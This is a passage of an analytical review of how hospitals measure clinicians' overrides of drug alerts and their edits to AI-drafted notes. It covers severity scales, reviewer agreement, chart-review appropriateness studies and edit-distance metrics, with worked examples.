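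An outcome grade also depends on luck and on other people. A prescriber's tenfold overdose is category B if a pharmacist intercepts it and category I if it kills the patient. The letters are also not evenly spaced, so an analyst shouldn't convert them to numbers and average them. For example, a patient who needs resuscitation and then recovers completely seems to belong in H, one step above a patient with permanent harm in G.

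Comparisons over many years also need care, because the definitions behind the category letters have changed. NCC MERP's *Two Decades* describes a revision that broadened harm to include pain and extended categories E to I to errors that "may have contributed to" harm. A hospital could have reported a higher number of harmful errors after that revision without any change in its care. The 2022 revision was cosmetic and, according to NCC MERP, changed the colours on the chart.

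### Why the grades come apart

The people who set an alert's tier know about the drugs but not the patient. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) collects reports of alerts that were valid in general but did not apply to the patient, including pregnancy warnings for men. A warning that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy deserves a high tier, but a doctor prescribing that drug to a man should ignore it.

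Serious harm can also follow a low-tier alert. Suppose two drugs together lower blood pressure slightly, and a committee places the pair in the bottom tier because most people would not notice the drop. A frail 85-year-old takes both, gets dizzy, falls and breaks her hip. The hospital might record category F harm after an alert in a side panel that nobody had to read. A study restricted to top-tier overrides would not include her case.

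### Tracing the 88.2% figure

*What Clinical Decision Support Should and Shouldn't Decide* (2026), an article by Videra Health, which sells AI for behavioural health, reports that prescribers overrode 88.2% of the most severe alerts in "one evaluation", which it doesn't name. The article presents this figure as evidence that clinicians have given up on decision support, describing it as the story of "a tool that lost the room".

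Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that prescribers at a hospital in Leuven overrode 33,888 of 38,409 "very severe" alerts (88.2%) between January 2019 and January 2021. This figure describes one hospital, excludes intensive care, and covers only 64 pairs of drugs or drug classes, which the hospital's own experts had put in the top severity tier.

Almost half of the alerts (19,143) warned about combining two anticoagulants, drugs that reduce blood clotting. The combination can cause serious bleeding, so the tier is reasonable. But the software checked for interacting drugs within seven days either side of a new prescription. Doctors often switch a patient from one anticoagulant to another around an operation, and the alert fired even if they had correctly timed the switch to avoid any overlap. Prescribers overrode 92.2% of these alerts, most often giving the reason "no concurrent therapy".

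These switches account for much of the volume, but leaving out the anticoagulant pairs lowers the rate only to about 84%. Another third of the alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing that can indicate a risk of a dangerous rhythm. The software did not check the patient's latest tracing, so doctors also got alerts for patients whose tracing was normal.

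The hospital's pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and took no action on 96.8%, because they judged the interaction irrelevant or the override justified. The exceptions included 88 dangerous cases, out of 8,159 anticoagulant overrides reviewed, in which the patient was on both drugs even though the prescriber had given the usual reason that there was no concurrent therapy. Van De Sijpe and colleagues take this as a strong sign of alert fatigue, which seems fair because a doctor who had read the warning and checked the prescriptions would have seen the overlap.

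The evidence that prescribers had lost trust in the system is weaker. The study that reported the 88.2% also included a survey at the same hospital, in which 153 of 173 physicians (88.4%) rated the alerts moderately to very useful, and 84 said that in the past three months they had changed a prescription because of one. Only about one in ten physicians answered, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Still, the survey is a direct measure of what doctors thought of the system, and Videra Health's interpretation leaves it out.

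An American study found an override rate about one percentage point from the Leuven rate but reached a nearly opposite judgement of the prescribers. Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined a newly installed record system. According to AHRQ's summary, clinicians overrode 87% of high-priority alerts, and chart review found only 0.5% appropriate, apparently meaning 0.5% of the overrides. Part of the difference in judgement may come from method, since the Leuven figure treats every override that a pharmacist left alone as justified.

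### RADPEER and disagreement between radiologists

Radiologists have long graded one another's work with RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology. More than 18,000 had taken part by the time of *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*, by Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues. A radiologist reading a new scan often has an earlier scan of the same area to compare it with, and she scores the report on that earlier scan. A score of 1 means she agrees with the report, 2 means her colleague made an understandable miss, and 3 means the colleague missed something radiologists should usually catch. She can add "a" to a 2 or 3 if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically, or "b" if it is likely to.

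The number grades how excusable the miss was, and only the letter reflects its significance for the patient. A barely visible early tumour might be scored 2b and an obvious but long-healed rib fracture 3a, so anyone who treats 3 as more severe than 2 will rank these two in the wrong order. Records of AI corrections could usefully keep the two judgements separate, because how easy an error is to spot doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

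Radiologists may also be lenient with each other. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that RADPEER reviewers report fewer discrepancies than critics would expect, while blinded research studies find disagreement of up to 30% or more. One explanation is that reviewers are reluctant to criticise colleagues. Another is that research studies include more abnormal scans, which give readers more to disagree about. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used RADPEER to compare reports from five AI models with reports by radiologists. They hid the source of each report from the three reviewers, which should prevent reviewers from being easier on colleagues or harder on AI models.

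Other AI studies use the name RADPEER for scales that run opposite to ACR's, so that higher scores are better. *Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation* gives 5 for complete agreement and 1 for a discrepancy likely to affect treatment. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports average RADPEER scores of 4.30 for reports written with AI help and 4.14 for those without. Neither average is possible on ACR's own scale. On its *RADPEER* page, ACR announces a replacement, RADPEER QI, that combines scoring with case discussions from which radiologists can learn.

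### Whether reviewers agree

RADPEER has been in routine use for years, but radiologists often give the same case different scores. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) reports a study in which 21 specialists at the University of Washington scored 25 cases from a file of known discrepancies. Agreement was poor on the four-point version then in use, with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging the scores into two groups (1 or 2 against 3 or 4) raised kappa only to 0.20.

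In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists disagreed on whether there was a discrepancy. The test was hard because it included no routine cases on which everyone would have agreed. Leila Bender, who led the study, and her colleagues concluded that the scores had "little worth", as Health Imaging reported, and questioned their use for comparing physicians.

Results for AI errors look similar. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, two radiologists and a senior trainee graded 572 wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as low, moderate or high severity, and their kappa was 0.18. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, reviewers graded AI answers about bone stress injuries on several qualities. They agreed well on most of the qualities and least on harm.

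Wu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 95.5% agreement, but it isn't comparable. They counted experts as agreeing when their ratings of an action fell within two points of each other, and didn't correct for chance. The figure also applies to actions rated appropriate or inappropriate. Reviewers seem to agree more about whether an override was appropriate than about how severe an error is. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. Reviewers judging appropriateness can often consult a guideline, but those grading potential harm have to imagine what the next clinician would do and how the patient would respond.

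Merging severity levels is a common remedy for disagreement between graders. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), which tested the NCC MERP index on 27 scenarios, notes that raters could see some categories as substantially the same. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* reduced eight levels to four (unknown, none, minor to moderate, and severe) and required at least 70% of its experts to agree. A shorter scale loses detail, but that detail is of little use if it depends on who did the grading.

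AI models could grade far more overrides than clinicians have time for, but there appear to be no direct tests of how well their severity grades match clinicians' grades. The closest evidence is about finding errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 12 radiologists and two models looked for errors in reports. When the model DeepSeek-R1 was given no examples, its agreement with the radiologists (kappa) ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. When it was given a few, the range was 0.09 to 0.45. Kappas between pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.02 to 0.66.

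A model can therefore agree with radiologists about as well as they agree with each other when finding mistakes, but grading the harm is a different task. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) has a detailed rubric for grading harm, in which the grader separates harmful advice from harmful omissions and then rates the severity. A model could apply such a rubric thousands of times and be consistently wrong, so a hospital would first need to compare a sample of the model's grades with those of several clinicians.

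### A severity-weighted override score

Some analysts want a single number that reflects severity. The usual method is to give each grade a weight, multiply the number of overrides at that grade by its weight, and add up the results. Per 1,000 outputs, the score is

score = 1,000 × (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃) / N

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of minor, moderate and severe overrides, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, and N is the number of outputs shown. Take two invented clinics, each with 1,000 outputs.

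| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | All overrides | Score with weights 1, 3, 10 | Score with weights 1, 2, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic X | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 134 | 114 |
| Clinic Y | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 150 | 80 |

With the first set of weights, clinic X scores 90 + 24 + 20 = 134 and clinic Y scores 20 + 30 + 100 = 150, so Y looks worse. With the second set, X scores 90 + 16 + 8 = 114 and Y scores 20 + 20 + 40 = 80, so X looks worse. If a moderate override has a weight of 3 and a severe one has a weight of 8, the clinics tie at 130. Severity scales put harms in order but don't establish whether a severe override is as bad as four minor ones or ten, so the clinics' ranking depends on the weights chosen.

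Small disagreements between reviewers can reverse the ranking too. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, regrading three of clinic Y's ten severe overrides as moderate lowers its score from 150 to 129, below clinic X's. Given kappas of 0.2 or less, a second reviewer could easily grade three of them differently.

Analysts should therefore fix the weights before seeing the data, and publish the count at each grade so that readers can try other weights. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* set its weights in advance for errors in reading blood acidity, with the highest for false reassurance about patients with more than one disorder. The average harm score was 0.064 for intensive care physicians and 0.184 for ChatGPT. The median was zero for both, so the difference came from a minority of cases and depends heavily on the weights given to those errors.

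Anyone reporting a weighted score must also state which of the three severities it uses. Weighting overrides by the alert's tier would count every correctly timed switch between anticoagulants in Leuven as a severe override, so a surgical ward that manages such switches well would score very poorly.

### Choosing which overrides to review

Severity is more useful for deciding which overrides to check first. Leuven's pharmacists review overrides of top-tier alerts during a daily medication check. The check is staffed by half a full-time post, which could not cover every alert in the hospital. Physicians accepted 79.2% of the 453 recommendations that resulted from these reviews.

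The severity tier gives only a rough order, though. Within the "very severe" tier, pharmacists made a recommendation in 80 of 7,216 reviews (1.1%) of the most common anticoagulant pair, compared with 19 of 107 (17.8%) for pairs in which one drug speeds up the body's breakdown of the other. A hospital with limited staff could use these rates alongside the tier to decide which overrides to review first, while still reviewing the anticoagulant pairs because a missed overlap can cause major bleeding. Even for the pairs with the highest rate, pharmacists made no recommendation for more than four in five overrides, and they had to look at the individual patient to know which ones needed one.

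## Judging whether an override was right

Someone has to read the patient's chart to judge whether a doctor was right to keep a warfarin order despite an alert. Researchers have done this for thousands of overrides, mostly of rule-based drug alerts, and their methods have become fairly standard. Their results range from almost all overrides being right to almost none. Hospitals' alerts differ, and reviewers define "right" differently.

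### How a chart review works

Reviewers start by drawing a sample, because a decision that a doctor made in seconds can take much longer to assess. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 of the 39,286 drug alerts that appeared in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center, Seoul, between August 2019 and June 2020. For each of 20 drugs, they randomly picked ten alerts logged as overrides and up to ten that were not. Many researchers review only overrides, which saves work but misses cases where a doctor followed bad advice.

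The team then writes down what would make a response acceptable for each type of alert. Slight and colleagues, who studied interaction alerts in primary care around Boston, set time limits for monitoring. A prescriber who said she would monitor a patient on warfarin had to order a clotting test within three weeks. For methotrexate, which can damage the bone marrow, she had to order a test within three days. If she said the patient had already tolerated the combination, five half-lives of the newer drug had to have passed, roughly the time a regularly taken drug needs to reach its full level. The doctor in the warfarin example booked a test for the same week, so she would pass.

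Two or more reviewers (in Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse) rate each case independently, and the team calculates kappa from these first ratings. The reviewers then settle their disagreements by discussion, or a further reviewer decides. Published percentages come from the settled verdicts, so they don't show how often the reviewers initially disagreed.

### Rating the alert and the response separately

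Overriding a wrong alert can be the right response, so in the framework that McCoy and colleagues published in 2012, reviewers rate the alert and the response separately. Park and colleagues adapted this framework.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate alert | Successful alert: the clinician follows good advice | Non-adherence: the clinician overrides good advice |
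| Inappropriate alert | Justifiable override: the clinician rejects bad advice | Unintended adverse consequence: the clinician follows bad advice |

When the doctor in the earlier example cancelled ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, the alert was successful. Keeping the ibuprofen without good reason would have been non-adherence. An alert can also be wrong, as when the software has an old weight for a patient and warns that a correct dose is too high. Overriding that warning is justifiable. If the doctor cuts the dose instead, the patient gets too little of the drug because of the alert.

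Her warfarin override fits the table less well. The warning was sound, and so was her decision to continue with a lower dose and an early test. The case therefore belongs in the cell for successful alerts, even though the log records it as an override. The framework has no separate cell for a good override of a good alert. This gap matters for interaction warnings because doctors can often manage the risk without avoiding the combination.

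The Seoul alerts were passive, so doctors gave no reasons for overriding them. Park and colleagues added a category for cases the reviewers could not decide.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Undecidable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriate alert | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Inappropriate alert | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 353 | 23 | 6 | 382 |

The Seoul physicians responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, or 92.4%. This rate doesn't by itself show good judgement, because a doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have scored 92.7%, assuming that rejecting a bad alert is always appropriate. Of the 382 alerts, 354 were bad and 28 were good. The physicians followed 13 of the 28 good alerts.

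The eight inappropriate responses to inappropriate alerts are harder to interpret. The framework calls them unintended adverse consequences, but Park and colleagues did not check whether any of the patients were harmed.

The reviewers often disagreed before their discussion. Kappa was 0.47 for whether the alert was appropriate and only 0.28 for whether the response was. These values may be low partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. For example, if two reviewers each approved 92% of responses, they would agree on about 85% of cases by chance alone (0.92² + 0.08²), and a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they actually agreed on about 89%.

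The two reviewers' overall agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because they disagree about the cases that matter most. Out of 100 responses, each would mark eight as inappropriate, but only about three would be marked by both. The count of 23 inappropriate responses in Seoul therefore probably depends a good deal on the discussion that followed the first ratings.

The definition of an appropriate alert may have added to the disagreement. The alert had to suit the patient's condition and also to have helped the physician write the order. An alert that the physician ignored might suit the patient without having helped. At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, set out to assess separately whether an alert's content was appropriate and whether it was relevant to the patient. Reviewers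 can check the content against drug references, so judging it separately should at least show where they disagree.

### Withdrawn orders that came back

The Seoul charts also showed overrides that were not recorded as overrides in the log. Many physicians withdrew an order after an alert and later entered the same order again, but the log recorded the withdrawal as acceptance of the advice. Park and colleagues counted the case as an override if the patient got an identical prescription within 48 hours.

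With this definition, they counted 355 of 382 alerts (92.9%) as overridden, made up of 340 justifiable overrides and 15 cases of non-adherence. An earlier study from the same hospital, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), used only the log and reported a rate of 61.9%.

The re-entered orders don't explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues chose the 20 drugs because physicians frequently overrode alerts about them, which would raise the rate under any definition. They left out drug interaction alerts and others that were hard to judge. The hospital had also replaced the commercial database behind its alerts, so some rules would have changed between the studies.

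A comparison within the sample avoids these problems. The log recorded 200 of the 382 alerts as overrides and 182 as something else. Even if all 200 were true overrides, at least 155 (85%) of the other 182 must have been overrides too. For these drugs, log entries showing that a physician had accepted the advice were usually wrong.

Checking a log's accuracy may not expose this problem. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 102,887 alerts in the same emergency department and found that physicians overrode 63.8%. They used rules to identify overrides. For example, a dose alert counted as overridden if the physician left the dose unchanged. A doctor and a nurse checked a sample, agreed well (kappa 0.82), and found the rules 95% accurate. But the rules applied to the order that had set off the alert, so they could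 be accurate about that order and still miss an identical one the next morning.

The 48-hour rule can also err in the opposite direction, by counting a doctor as having overridden an alert that she took seriously. For example, she might withdraw a drug because of a warning about the patient's kidneys, then order it again when a new blood test is normal. A reviewer could identify such cases by checking what changed in the chart between the two orders.

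The log was also a poor guide to the quality of the alerts. Reviewers judged 7.0% of the alerts logged as overrides to be appropriate, compared with 7.7% of the rest, so a hospital that used logged overrides to identify the bad alerts in this sample would have done little better than choosing at random.

### How often reviewers approve of overrides

Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides and judged 158 of them (32%) inappropriate. Of these 158 overrides, 45 involved drugs that could together cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The danger was serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal excess of the chemical messenger serotonin, in 34 overrides. In 26, it was damage to the heart or its rhythm.

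The 496 overrides came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, eight from each, so the 32% is not a reliable estimate for all 1,718 prescribers in the practices. The verdicts also depended heavily on the drugs involved. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the overrides against published evidence and treated certain combinations as inappropriate. This method identifies dangerous pairs, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular patient had a good reason to take both drugs.

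A pharmacist then read the charts for the 338 overrides that had passed and found that the prescribers had done what was needed in 214 cases. Of the 121 who had promised to monitor the patient, only 43 (35.5%) did so within the time limits, and of the 35 who had promised to adjust the dose, 21 did. If an override is appropriate only when the prescriber follows through, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%.

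The overall figure was similar for hospital inpatients. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but this share varied greatly by type of alert.

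The table compares these results with an intensive care study from 2016 and 2017. The intensive care percentages and the inpatient percentage for interactions come from the 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

| Subject of the alert | Appropriate overrides, Nanji and colleagues | Appropriate overrides, intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate drug | 98% | Not included |
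| Allergy | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Drug on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% | Not included |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Dose | Not given | 43.9% |

The kidney alerts differ most, and the main reason seems to be the alerts themselves. The intensive care hospital had recently replaced its own record system, whose kidney alerts staff had refined over the years, with a commercial one. The new system also warned about routine orders for electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium, and these warnings accounted for half of the kidney overrides in the study. The researchers considered them clinically insignificant, so doctors were right to dismiss them.

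Improving the alerts can lower the share of a doctor's overrides that are appropriate, even if her behaviour doesn't change. For example, a doctor might reject every wrong alert and follow half of the right ones. If 10 of 100 alerts are right, she overrides five right alerts and 90 wrong ones, so 95% of her overrides are appropriate. If 80 of 100 are right, she overrides 40 right alerts and 20 wrong ones, so only 33% are appropriate. The share of appropriate overrides therefore can't be used to compare clinicians, or their trust, unless the alerts they receive are about equally good.

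The share of overrides that reviewers approve for the same type of alert also differs between countries. Reviewers approved nearly all the allergy overrides in the study by Nanji and colleagues, but fewer than half of those that Alsaidan and colleagues sampled in Riyadh. The Riyadh sample was small, and the difference could come from the alerts, the prescribers or the reviewers' criteria, so the percentage from one hospital is a poor guide to the percentage at another.

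In the 2020 review's 23 studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, a wider spread than for override rates. The review's ranges for particular types of alert are less reliable. For drug interactions, it gives the upper end as 95% in one place and 84% in another. The lower end, 0%, comes from a study that reviewed only overrides for which the prescriber had picked "inaccurate warning", and only 15 of those concerned interactions. For kidney alerts, the review's range starts at 27%, but its table includes a study with 12%.

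All these studies examined rule-based alerts, and most of the data are from before 2020. More recently, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found that override rates for interaction alerts were still high in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that pools earlier studies. They also called for standardised metrics and warned that overrides without clinical justification put patients at risk. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, cites earlier literature for override rates that can exceed 90%. Neither paper gives a percentage that could be applied to recommendations from a language model, because a language model's errors don't come from fixed rules.

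### Whether inappropriate overrides lead to harm

If reviewers' verdicts are meaningful, patients should fare worse after overrides that reviewers call inappropriate. The five studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that looked at adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine) all found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

The intensive care study found 16.5 definite or possible adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides. Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer. Another intensive care study, limited to dose alerts, found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

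| Subject of the alert | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Patient's age | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |

The headline rates of 16.5 and 2.74 match the simple averages of these columns. A simple average gives a handful of overrides about elderly patients the same weight as the interaction overrides, which made up nearly three quarters of the sample. The interaction row therefore better summarizes what usually happened, and its difference, 11.4 against 2.0, is still large.

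The researchers followed 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug and found 56 events, only four of which they classed as definite. The other 52 could have had another cause, such as the illness that brought the patient to intensive care. In 36 cases the event was a long QT interval, which is not an injury the patient would notice.

The method is also somewhat circular, because one criterion for judging an override was the patient's QT interval before the drugs, and an interval above 500 milliseconds afterwards counted as an event. A patient who started close to that limit was more likely to have an override judged inappropriate, and also to cross the limit whatever the doctor did. For example, the patient who had the one life-threatening event arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds, received another drug that could lengthen it, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days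 later. Reviewers could say only that the override was possibly related.

The results for allergy and kidney alerts are harder to explain in this way, and the studies agree on the direction, so it is reasonable to conclude that reviewers can pick out riskier overrides. None of these comparisons assigned patients at random, so it is unknown how much harm clinicians would have prevented by following the alerts.

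### Hindsight and missing information

A reviewer reads the chart after the outcome is known. If the patient on warfarin and amiodarone bleeds four days after the override, a reviewer who has read about the bleed will find it hard to judge the lower dose and the planned test as she would have on the day of the override. If the patient does well, the reviewer may be too generous to a doctor who took a careless risk.

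The intensive care study blinded reviewers for one of its two judgements. A researcher summarised the relevant notes and results, and the reviewers who decided whether an adverse drug event had occurred did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate. Reviewers who judge appropriateness also need to be blinded, to everything that happened after the override.

Hiding later events from reviewers makes criteria like those of Slight and colleagues hard to apply, because checking whether a doctor ordered a test within three weeks requires reading the next three weeks of the chart. Reviewers could first judge the decision from what was in the chart at the time, and someone else could then check whether the promised test or dose change took place. Reporting the two results separately would also show whether a hospital's problem is poor decisions or poor follow-up.

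Hindsight can make an override look better or worse reasoned than it was. In 80 of the Boston overrides, the prescriber chose "other" and typed no explanation. The reviewer found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. The prescriber may have had that reason in mind, or may have clicked without thinking and been lucky. A verdict of "appropriate" means that the decision suited the patient, but it doesn't establish that the doctor read the alert, and some justifiable overrides will be made purely out of habit.

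The chart may also omit the fact that justified the override. The doctor may have phoned a cardiologist, or the patient may have told her that he took both drugs for years under another physician. In 78 of the Boston overrides, the prescriber said the patient had already tolerated the combination, and the records supported this in 63. In the other 15, the claim may have been false, or true but never recorded. According to the 2020 review, too, the accuracy of these judgements depends entirely on what the charts contain.

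Reviewers could fill some of these gaps by asking the prescriber about the override within a day or two, while she still remembers the patient. Her answer would be biased, since few doctors will admit that they dismissed a warning unread. But if she had phoned a cardiologist, for example, she could name him and the reviewer could confirm the call.

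## Edits to notes and messages drafted by AI

Record systems can keep both the AI draft and the version the clinician signed. Comparing the two shows exactly what the clinician changed, which is more than most alert logs show. But it doesn't show why the clinician made those changes, or whether they read the parts they left alone.

### Comparing a draft with the signed version

The analyst first has to match the parts of the AI draft to the parts of the signed note. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, did this for notes from University of California clinics that were trying out two commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. They split each version into sentences and scored pairs of sentences for similarity. Pairs that scored 97 or more counted as unchanged, and those from 75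 to just under 97 counted as replacements. Draft sentences without a match counted as dropped, and signed sentences without a match counted as inserted. A word-by-word comparison then identified the words the clinician had removed or added in each replaced sentence.

In the earlier example, the draft reads "He takes amiodarone twice a day" and the signed note reads "He takes amiodarone once a day". These sentences are similar enough to match, so the comparison shows one changed word. The draft's paragraph about the patient's knee has no match in the signed note and counts as several dropped sentences.

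The cut-offs can hide important changes. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The patient reports no chest pain at rest or when climbing the stairs", and the doctor deletes "no". On a common similarity measure based on shared characters, the two versions score about 98. An analyst using a cut-off of 97 would count the sentence as unchanged, although its meaning has reversed.

Once the texts are aligned, the usual summary is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the signed text. Dividing it by the length of the note gives the share of words changed:

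share changed = (words added + words deleted + words substituted) / words in the note

When edit distance is expressed as a percentage of a note's length, the result depends on whether that length is the draft's or the signed note's. If a doctor's only edit is to cut 120 words from a 300-word draft, the deletions are 40% of the draft but 67% of the 180-word signed note. If she cuts 200 words instead, the deletions are 200% of the signed note. Moving a paragraph can also inflate the distance, because a simple word-level comparison counts the moved words as both deletions and additions.

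### Why the amount of change misleads

The size of an edit doesn't show its clinical importance. A doctor who deletes "no" from "no chest pain" changes 0.3% of a 300-word note, but the patient may now need urgent tests. Another doctor might restyle a paragraph and change 40% of the note without altering anything a colleague would act on. An analyst who looked only at heavily edited notes would miss the chest pain correction.

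The same measures are common in research on replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and lists edit distance and message length among the usual metrics. It also reports that the drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves, so a good deal of the editing may consist of cutting text.

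*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives a real example. Software drafted a 103-word reply to a patient who had written about knee and elbow pain. The physician sent a 59-word reply, so the physician must have deleted at least 44 words, or 43% of the draft. The draft had told the patient where to find test results and invited them to book another appointment. Removing sentences like these would produce a large edit distance even if they were all true.

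Some researchers estimate the editing burden without observing any edits. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI replies with those from health professionals. The researchers also analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. That may well be true, but two good replies to the same patient can share few words, so the difference between an AI reply and one a doctor wrote independently will tend to overstate how much the doctor would have changed the AI draft.

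### Sorting the changes by type

An analyst has to sort changes by purpose to learn more than how much clinicians edited. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) starts by dividing the changes into *atomic edits*, each the smallest change that reflects a single intention of the clinician. A doctor who corrects the amiodarone dose in both the medication history and the plan has made one atomic edit, because both corrections have the same reason.

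The table applies five common purposes to the amiodarone patient's note. Some of the edits are new to the example.

| Purpose | Change | Is it a correction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error repair | "Twice a day" becomes "once a day" | Yes |
| Omission filled | The doctor adds the clotting test planned for later that week | Only if the software had the information |
| Style | She cuts the long paragraph about his knee | No |
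| Terminology | "Blood thinner" becomes "anticoagulant" | No |
| Billing | She adds how long the visit lasted | Usually not |

The clotting test is the difficult case. If the doctor told the patient about it while the scribe was running, the draft should have included it, but if she decided on the test after he left, the software could not have included it. Jeong and colleagues call an edit *grounded* when the material given to the model supports it and *ungrounded* when it doesn't.

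Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 visits in more than 50 specialties and estimated that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one ungrounded edit. An analyst who treated every added fact as a correction would therefore blame the software for leaving out information that nobody said during the visit. Such additions are also weak evidence about trust, since a doctor who relies on the scribe completely still has to add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit.

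The 45% comes from a product made by one company, Abridge, and several of the researchers have ties to that company. A language model extracted the edits and labelled their purposes. The analysis focused on the assessment and plan, where doctors record their diagnosis and next steps. Doctors are more likely to add their own thinking there than in a section such as the patient's account of symptoms, so the share could be lower in other sections.

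Jeong and colleagues divide clinical edits into five subtypes: repairing a factual error, filling an omission, condensing, making a statement more or less specific, and making it more or less confident. None of these is specific to billing. If a doctor adds the length of a visit so that her clinic can charge for it, she would probably appear to have filled an omission. *Clinician as editor* (Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues, 2024), an essay on AI scribes, lists reimbursement and legal protection among the reasons clinicians write notes. A hospital that wants to count corrections should give billing changes their own label.

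### Changes in terminology and tone

Three analyses of notes from UC Irvine Health describe how clinicians change the wording of AI drafts. The first, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections by 241 clinicians to find everyday terms that clinicians had replaced with clinical ones. It counted a substitution when the final section no longer had an everyday term from the draft and had gained its dictionary equivalent.

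Researchers found 7,576 substitutions of one term for another with a similar meaning, in 5.8% of sections. For example, "high blood pressure" became "hypertension" and "sugar" became "glucose". These edits were not corrections, because the drafts were not wrong. The more frequent pairs included "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug". Some of those may be coincidences, because a section can lose one word and gain the other in unrelated sentences.

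Cho and colleagues report that substitutions accounted for about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted, though their totals for each section imply about 0.7%. Most of the other editing shortened the notes. Between draft and signed note, the number of everyday terms fell by 28.1% and the number of clinical terms by 29.1%. The vocabulary as a whole did not become more clinical, although Cho and colleagues describe a consistent shift towards clinical terminology. The drafts had about 85 everyday terms for every 100 clinical ones, and the signed notes had about 86.

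Zhou and colleagues studied hedging, the use of words such as "likely" and "possibly" that make a statement less certain. In 4,803 of 62,811 note sections, clinicians replaced text that had no hedging with text that had some. In 3,135, they removed all the hedging from the sentences they rewrote. The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times.

Such an edit corrects an error only if the draft misrepresented what the doctor said during the visit. If she told the patient that he probably had a virus and the draft said that he had one, adding "likely" is a correction. But the draft was faithful if she sounded confident in the room and became more cautious on paper. In earlier interviews cited by Zhou and colleagues, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. Comparing the draft with the edited note cannot show whether the doctor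 corrected an error or added caution she had not expressed to the patient.

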